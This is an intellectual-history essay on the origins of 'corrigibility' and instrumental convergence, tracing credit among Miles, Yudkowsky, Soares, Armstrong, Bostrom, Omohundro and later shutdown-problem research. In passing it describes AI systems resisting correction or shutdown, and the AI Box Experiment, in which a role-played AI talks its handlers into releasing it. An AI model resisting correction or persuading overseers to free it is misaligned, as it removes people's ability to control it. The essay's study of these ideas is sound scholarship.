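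Another commenter was 94% confident that the word came from a Facebook thread in which Yudkowsky had asked for help naming the concept and Miles had suggested it. A link to the thread soon appeared. In May 2014, Miles had written under a post on Yudkowsky's page that he would call it "Corrigible Reasoning". He gave a dictionary definition of "corrigible", capable of being corrected or reformed, and added that AIs without the property would be "incorrigible".

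Yudkowsky thanked the commenter and agreed that Miles had invented the word. He also asked people to distinguish inventing a concept from naming it, and suggested saying that Miles had proposed a name for "concepts previously discussed at MIRI". Holtman changed his post accordingly.

The Facebook comment is dated, public and about five months older than the paper, so it settles who named the concept unless someone finds an earlier use. It also supports Yudkowsky's distinction, because Miles was offering a name for something that someone else had already described. The 2015 paper doesn't mention Miles, but it uses the phrase "corrigible reasoning".

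Holtman said he had relied mainly on Paul Christiano's post *Corrigibility* (2017), in which Christiano wrote that he believed the concept "was introduced in the context of AI by Eliezer and named by Robert Miles". Yudkowsky later asked people to divide the credit the same way. The discovery of the Facebook comment confirmed that Miles named the concept. That Yudkowsky introduced it is still one person's belief, though *Creating Friendly AI* supports it.

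### What Yudkowsky's mistake is worth

Yudkowsky was wrong about a fairly simple fact from about seven years earlier, though he was partly right, because there had been some brainstorming. He seems to have remembered looking for a name and forgotten who found it, an easy mistake after years of using the word. He had no obvious reason to lie, since anyone could look up the thread, and he accepted the correction immediately.

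The people who credited Miles weren't entirely independent sources. Holtman got the claim from Christiano, and the commenter who remembered the thread also cited Christiano's post. If nobody had found the Facebook comment, the only evidence for Miles would have been one hesitant sentence from Christiano and the commenter's recollection, against Yudkowsky's own hesitant memory.

This mistake is a good reason to be careful with Yudkowsky's memory of a lost message about molecules shaped like paperclips. Like the mistaken memory, that one is of a specific detail, but it was older when he reported it, and nobody has found the message. The mistake shows that he can sincerely remember originating something he got from someone else, though not that he is usually wrong.

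The 2025 supplement may contain a similar slip. It says that the 2014 paper introduced the term "AI alignment problem". The version published in 2015 describes AIs as "aligned" with their programmers but doesn't contain the full term, though an earlier draft may have contained it.

### Dividing the credit

Yudkowsky has the best claim to the concept of corrigibility. In 2001 he described an AI that helps its programmers find and correct its faults, doesn't deceive them, and agrees to safeguards against its own later mistakes. No similar earlier text seems to be known.

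However, Yudkowsky's 2001 version was weaker than the 2015 definition in one respect. The AI in it cooperates because it agrees that correction is a good idea, and he expected it to disagree openly if the programmers tried to make a change that could permanently damage its friendliness. The 2015 definition requires the AI to cooperate with whatever its creators regard as a correction, which matters most when the AI thinks they are wrong.

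Armstrong has the best claim to the first technical work, and he devised the method at the center of the 2015 paper. People sometimes forget this. When commenting on someone else's draft, Holtman had to ask for Armstrong's name to be added to the reference for the 2015 paper, and pointed out that Armstrong came up with indifference methods. In Holtman's view, the paper's main historical contribution was its list of criteria, since the design it tested didn't meet them.

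All four authors share the credit for those criteria, and Miles deserves the credit for the word "corrigibility". Nothing published shows which author wrote which part. Soares is the first author and presented the paper at the conference. Arbital attributes an argument against Armstrong's original method to Yudkowsky and Fallenstein. That argument is about the same flaw as the example of the cranes, so Fallenstein deserves more credit than the usual citation, "Soares et al.", suggests.

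Corrigibility is the only one of the four ideas that nobody seems to credit to Good, Vinge, Omohundro or Bostrom. Omohundro and Bostrom did explain why an AI would resist correction, and the 2015 paper cites both for this. (It also attributes the phrase "goal-content integrity" to Omohundro, although Bostrom coined it.) In their supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares call this point neither surprising nor novel, and say that some science fiction writer may well have thought of it in the 1940s.

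### Whether it is still one idea

Recent technical work mostly credits the 2015 paper. In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Nayebi (2026) attributes the five requirements to Soares and colleagues. He proves that no AI that maximizes a single stream of rewards can satisfy all five in every environment of a certain broad class. He also gives the first complete formal solution within the "off-switch game", a model in which an AI can act, wait for a person's approval or switch itself off.

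Nayebi's AI has five separate goals: deferring to people, keeping the switch usable, telling the truth, avoiding drastic effects, and doing its job. He ranks them in that order and weights them so that no gain in a lower goal can justify a loss in a higher one. In the simplest version, the AI waits for approval whenever it can. This is stricter than the 2015 model, in which the AI works until someone presses the button. He also proved that an AI can be corrigible and still do more harm than good, for example if the person in charge approves the wrong things.

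Other researchers have stayed close to the original problem. Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, proved three theorems suggesting that agents meeting some seemingly innocuous conditions will often try to keep the shutdown button from being pressed, or to get it pressed, even when doing so leaves them worse off. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2026) calls a goal corrigible if it allows changes that people request through designated channels, and gives a method for making nearly any goal corrigible without making the AI perform worse.

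Christiano meant something much broader by corrigibility. His corrigible AI also keeps him informed, helps him clarify what he wants, and helps him acquire resources and stay in control of them. It shuts down when he presses the button because it can tell that he wants it to, so it doesn't need a carefully balanced utility function. He expected a roughly corrigible AI to help people make it more corrigible, which would leave its designers considerable room for error.

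Yudkowsky was less hopeful, but he also came to use "corrigibility" to mean more than a shutdown button. Arbital's *Hard problem of corrigibility* describes an AI that sees itself as its programmers see it, as something unfinished and possibly flawed that they may rightly want to fix. This is close to his 2001 request that the programmers and the AI judge the AI's reliability as if it were a third party.

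Max Harms, a researcher at MIRI, proposes making corrigibility an AI's only goal and giving the AI no moral values of its own. In October 2025 he told interviewer Rob Wiblin that earlier researchers had tried to make an AI corrigible while also giving it a useful goal, such as curing cancer. He thinks this is fragile, because the useful goal gives the AI reasons to resist correction. *Corrigibility as a Singular Target* (Potham and Harms, 2025) proposes the same approach for foundation models, the large general-purpose systems behind today's chatbots.

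Harms's AI obeys the people in charge, acts cautiously, and tells them when something may be going wrong. This fits the 2015 definition well enough but conflicts with the fifth requirement, which gives the AI a separate goal to pursue whenever nobody is pressing the button. Harms calls his plan extremely dangerous and would prefer that companies slow down.

By 2021 Holtman had largely stopped using the word in his technical papers because people meant different things by it. Anyone crediting "corrigibility" to a particular person has to say which version they mean. The shutdown button comes from the four-author 2015 paper "Corrigibility", the broad version comes from Christiano, and the idea of an AI that wants its makers to correct it goes back to Yudkowsky in 2001.

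## What the authors had read of one another

Yudkowsky published a version of instrumental convergence six years before Omohundro and eleven years before Bostrom. The dates don't show whether either of them learned the idea from him, or how much he had learned from Good, Vinge and the people he argued with online.

### Yudkowsky's early reading

In September 1998, when he was eighteen, Yudkowsky told the Extropians list how he had found his subject. In *Singularity, Breaker of Dreams* (Yudkowsky, 1998), he describes growing up with *Great Mambo Chicken and the Transhuman Condition*, a popular book about scientists with extravagant plans for the future, and wanting to upload his mind, build his own planet and explore the galaxy.

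Yudkowsky borrowed Vinge's *True Names* from a library. On page 47 he read that human history would reach "a kind of singularity" and that the world would pass beyond our understanding. He thought that Vinge was right, and then that he now knew how he would spend the rest of his life. A few months later he published *Staring into the Singularity*.

This is better evidence than most recollections, because Yudkowsky wrote it about two years after the event, gave the page number and credited somebody else. In his 2008 post *My Childhood Death Spiral*, he says he "encountered" the intelligence explosion in 1996 but doesn't say where. He says it was "massively obvious in retrospect" that smarter minds would change the future more than any new material could. At eleven he had expected to work on nanotechnology, but he then came to see that as a mere tool. The two accounts are compatible, because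 an idea can seem obvious once someone else has stated it.

Yudkowsky took the idea of an intelligence explosion from Vinge. The 1998 message doesn't mention Good, but Vinge's 1993 essay quotes him at length, so Yudkowsky may have learned of Good's argument there.

Yudkowsky also called future superintelligences "Powers", a word from Vinge's 1992 novel *A Fire Upon the Deep*, in which a superintelligence threatens a galactic civilization. One LessWrong reader wondered whether Yudkowsky would have thought of Friendly AI several years earlier if he had learned of the singularity from that book instead of *True Names*. If he took the word from the novel, he probably would not have, because in 1998 he was still sure that the Powers would be ethical.

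### Did he start from a null string?

Yudkowsky's 2022 statement that he worked things out from a "null string" looks wrong given this history. One commenter said at the time that it didn't quite fit his own posts about his past. Another found it hard to believe that he hadn't learned from conversations, and pointed out that his 2013 paper draws on evidence about human evolution.

Yudkowsky answered the second reader, "Null string socially." He wrote that he had obviously looked at the world, but that this wasn't the same as needing somebody to nag him into it. The reader thought this made more sense but still called the original wording a vast overstatement. Someone else noted that a tweet linked from the list was about how much persuasion a person needs beyond the facts.

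On that reading, Vinge's book doesn't refute the statement. Vinge persuaded Yudkowsky that the singularity was coming, but the statement is about noticing its dangers. The twelve posts in *Yudkowsky's Coming of Age* are the best place to check whether he noticed the dangers unprompted, although he wrote them from memory about a decade later.

In *Raised in Technophilia*, Yudkowsky recalls reading Jerry Pournelle's *A Step Farther Out* when he was nine. Pournelle was answering writers who predicted that the Earth would soon run out of resources. Yudkowsky grew up distrusting anyone who said that technology has risks as well as benefits. He assumed they wanted either easy applause or an excuse to regulate technology out of existence.

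Yudkowsky first noticed a threat to human survival in 1997 or 1998, during a debate about molecular nanotechnology. Some of his fellow enthusiasts said that defending against nanotech weapons would be easy, citing unassailable walls of diamond. He replied that diamond doesn't stop a nuclear weapon and that attackers had had the advantage since 1945. By the end of the argument he had realized that everyone might die. Nobody had to persuade him, but by his own account he saw the danger only "once the topic actually came up."

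After the discovery, he still wanted to build AI as fast as possible, but now his reason was to build it before nanotechnology arrived.

Yudkowsky was in the same state of mind about AI in the 1998 message. He wrote that he was no longer sure that ethical Powers wouldn't take people apart "for spare atoms". He no longer believed that they would erase people only if threatened, since "simple efficiency may require it". He made a similar point about resources in *Creating Friendly AI* nearly three years later. This isn't yet instrumental convergence, because the message didn't say that machines with many different goals would do the same.

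At eighteen he had noticed that superintelligence might kill everyone, but he didn't see this as a reason to stop or conclude that anyone should try to prevent it. He argued that humanity would certainly die within a billion years anyway, and asked whether it would be so horrible to die giving birth to something greater. He said his commitment to the singularity would hardly change if the probabilities of such outcomes varied between 0% and 90%.

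Other people recognized before Yudkowsky did that intelligence doesn't necessarily bring morality, and he dismissed their objection. *That Tiny Note of Discord* says that he worked out his elaborate 1997 argument only "after some debate had passed", so his critics apparently pushed him to defend his mistaken view more carefully. His own reasoning led him to begin changing his mind in 2000 and to give up the old view a few years later.

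The "null string" statement therefore holds only in a narrow sense. By Yudkowsky's own account, nobody talked him into believing that AI was dangerous. But people had given him one of the central objections years before he accepted it, and an argument that someone rejects can still help him later. Others had prompted him, so his eventual view of the dangers was only partly independent.

### Bostrom's start and the email lists

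Bostrom came to the subject of superintelligence independently. Ough (2025), in *The Anti-Catastrophe League*, reports that Bostrom took a degree in philosophy, mathematics, logic and artificial intelligence at Gothenburg, and later studied computational neuroscience. In 1998 he published *How Long Before Superintelligence?* His 2003 paper cites it for the definition of superintelligence as an intellect far better than the best human brains in practically every field, and among works arguing that such an intellect might arrive within a few decades.

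Also in 1998, Bostrom, Robin Hanson and several others contributed to a published discussion of Vinge's idea of the singularity. Bostrom and Yudkowsky had therefore both read Vinge early on, which could explain some of their agreement.

They were also on the same email lists. Ough writes that Bostrom joined the Extropians in the 1990s and that Yudkowsky often corresponded with him, but doesn't say when they wrote or what about. Ough isn't always careful about who wrote what. He presents Bostrom's 2003 sentence about turning the Earth into paperclip facilities as the result of asking an AI to improve a factory's output, but the 2003 paper contains no such request. Still, it would be surprising if two active members of such a small community hadn't written to each other.

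A first version of Yudkowsky's long document was available to members of the Extropians list by 18 April 2001, when he invited comments on it in *"Friendly AI" appears at last!* (Yudkowsky, 2001). His message included the full table of contents, with "Convergent subgoals" as one of the headings.

That heading appeared two months before the June version of *Creating Friendly AI*, and any subscriber who opened the message could have seen it. Other headings covered correcting programmers' errors and a "flight recorder" for the AI, both part of the history of corrigibility. The announcement doesn't show who read the document. Yudkowsky also asked for comments and said he had already heard quite a few questions, so other people may have influenced the June version.

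### What Bostrom took from Yudkowsky by 2003

Bostrom knew some of Yudkowsky's work by 2003. Two of the ten references in his paper from that year are to Yudkowsky, the only author besides Bostrom himself to appear twice. The paper cites *Creating Friendly AI* for the view that a superintelligence's top goal should be friendliness. It also cites the AI Box Experiment, in which Yudkowsky played an imprisoned AI and tried to talk another person into releasing him, using only text. Bostrom called this "preliminary experimental evidence" that a superintelligence on an isolated computer could persuade its handlers to let it out.

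Bostrom dated *Creating Friendly AI* to 2003, two years late, and gave no other work in his references that date. He may have used the year he looked at the web page. If so, he was consulting the document while working on the paper that introduced his paperclip example.

He also used the word "supergoal" twice, although he usually wrote "top goal". "Supergoal" was Yudkowsky's word, but by then others on the mailing lists used it too. In May 2002, Goertzel and Yudkowsky argued in an SL4 thread called "supergoal stability". Goertzel compared an AI's goals to the weather and doubted that anyone could predict from first principles whether they would stay the same. He thought nobody could really study the question until there were AIs about as intelligent as chimpanzees. Yudkowsky answered that a mind trying to improve itself isn't drifting at random, and that seeing it that way would miss the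 forces that keep it on course.

A year later Bostrom argued that a superintelligence with a friendly top goal will stay friendly. He was answering the question that Goertzel and Yudkowsky had been debating, partly in their vocabulary, and he cited a document that already contained the argument, so influence is likely. But he called the point elementary, and the argument is short enough that a trained philosopher could easily have thought of it independently.

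### Influence in both directions

The two men's writings overlap in several other places, and Yudkowsky wasn't always first.

| Shared point | Earlier text | Later text |
|---|---|---|
| The choice about superintelligence will come sooner or later, so there is little reason to put it off | Yudkowsky, 1998 | Bostrom, 2003 |
| An AI could work out what people would want if they were wiser and had thought for longer | Bostrom, 2003 | Yudkowsky, 2004 |
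| People find a future more plausible if it would make a good story | Bostrom, 2002 | Their joint chapter, 2011 |
| Human minds fill only a tiny part of the space of possible minds | Yudkowsky, 2008 | Bostrom, 2012 |

The second row matters most for credit, because Burden et al. credit coherent extrapolated volition to Yudkowsky alone. In 2003 Bostrom suggested that programmers needn't always define a goal in detail. Instead, they could ask the superintelligence to estimate how people would judge an outcome if they had thought about it for a very long time, with better memories and more intelligence. Yudkowsky's 2004 proposal has much the same core idea.

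But Bostrom was describing a way to clarify a request, whereas Yudkowsky made the estimate the basis of the AI's purpose and developed the idea at much greater length. Philosophers had also long defined a person's good as what that person would want if fully informed, so both men may have adapted the same older idea.

Bostrom had undoubtedly read Yudkowsky closely by 2008. He co-edited *Global Catastrophic Risks*, which contains two chapters by Yudkowsky, one on AI and one on biases in thinking about disasters. Bostrom therefore knew Yudkowsky's account of the range of possible minds four years before he published the orthogonality thesis.

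Bostrom and Yudkowsky then wrote a chapter together, *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, which they circulated as a draft (Bostrom and Yudkowsky, 2011) before publishing it (Bostrom and Yudkowsky, 2014). Ough thinks this collaboration symbolized the arrival of Yudkowsky's unorthodox ideas in academia. But some of the ideas in it were Bostrom's, including the definition of "existential risk", which came from a 2002 paper.

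In the draft, Bostrom and Yudkowsky credit Good with the idea of the intelligence explosion. They reject the question of whether AIs in general will be good or evil, replying, "Exactly which AI design are you talking about?" They also answer Kurzweil's claim that intelligence is impossible to control because an intelligent being can get around any barrier. They grant that an AI might be able to rewrite itself into something hostile, but say it needn't want to, just as Gandhi wouldn't knowingly take a pill that made him want to kill people.

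Yudkowsky and Bostrom cite Omohundro's 2008 paper for this point rather than their own earlier work. Yudkowsky had published the same argument in 2001, and Bostrom had published it in 2003, using a friend as the example instead of Gandhi. Their choice of citation helps explain why later scholars credited Omohundro, and it shows that a citation can be poor evidence of where an author got an idea.

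In the 2012 paper, Bostrom quotes Yudkowsky's passage about magazine covers and cites another of his papers on the difficulty of giving an AI the right goals. He also uses "optimization process" as a neutral name for a mind, much as Yudkowsky had done since 2004. But he doesn't thank Yudkowsky in the acknowledgments, which name nine people, including Armstrong and Muehlhauser, and three anonymous referees. This is most likely because Yudkowsky didn't comment on the draft. The omission isn't evidence that his ideas were unimportant to the paper, and Muehlhauser, whom Bostrom does thank, was running Yudkowsky's institute by then.

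In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom credits Yudkowsky with coherent extrapolated volition and discusses it at length. He also uses "seed AI", a term Yudkowsky says he invented.

Bostrom began thinking about superintelligence on his own, took friendliness and the map of minds from Yudkowsky, and gave him the concept of existential risk. It is unknown whether Bostrom had read the section on convergent subgoals. He doesn't mention it in his 2003 or 2012 paper. He may never have reached those few pages, or he may have read and forgotten them.

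### Omohundro and Yudkowsky

Omohundro had fewer recorded dealings with Yudkowsky, and he seems to have developed his theory from economics. In his March 2008 summary, he traces the main theorem to von Neumann's work on utility in the 1940s and to later work by Robert Aumann and others. He writes about utility functions, whereas Yudkowsky wrote in 2001 about supergoals and subgoals. He doesn't mention Yudkowsky or Friendly AI.

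Omohundro does use one word from Yudkowsky's circle, "wireheading", for an AI raising its own score instead of doing its job, and he says that many people worry about it. Yudkowsky's April 2001 table of contents has two headings with that word. But science fiction writers had used "wirehead" for decades, so this suggests only that Omohundro knew what people in the community were discussing.

Omohundro had plenty of chances to hear about Yudkowsky's work. The Singularity Institute organized the 2007 conference where he presented his ideas about AI drives, and he later became one of its advisers. Goertzel, who had argued with Yudkowsky about the stability of goals, co-edited the volume that included Omohundro's 2008 paper.

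Omohundro said he made a number of additions to the version of the paper on his website because of comments from people at the conference, particularly Carl Shulman, who went on to write for the institute. He credited Shulman with the exception about revenge, so that idea didn't originate with Omohundro. But the exception only qualifies the theory, and he didn't credit Shulman with any of the drives.

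The 2008 summary doesn't show whether Omohundro had read the 2001 passage on convergent subgoals, so the verdict for this pair is "unknown". It seems more likely that he reached the idea independently. He credited Shulman for a fairly small suggestion, so he would probably have credited the passage too, and anyone who applied the economic theory of rational choice to a machine with an off switch might get the same results. The main reason for doubt is that he was in contact with the institute by September 2007, before he posted the paper that most people cite.

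Yudkowsky wrote his passage six years before Omohundro presented the drives, so he can't have taken it from that work. He had read Omohundro by 2011, when he and Bostrom cited him.

### Bostrom and Omohundro

Omohundro's influence on Bostrom is the easiest to establish, because Bostrom acknowledged it in a 2012 footnote. His references include three of Omohundro's papers, one then unpublished. Bostrom's version therefore derives from Omohundro's, though he added careful exceptions and a better name.

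Bostrom had argued for one part of instrumental convergence before Omohundro did, the claim that an AI will try to keep its present goals. He made the argument in his 2003 paper, in the paragraph right after the one that cites *Creating Friendly AI*, so this is the part he is most likely to have picked up from Yudkowsky.
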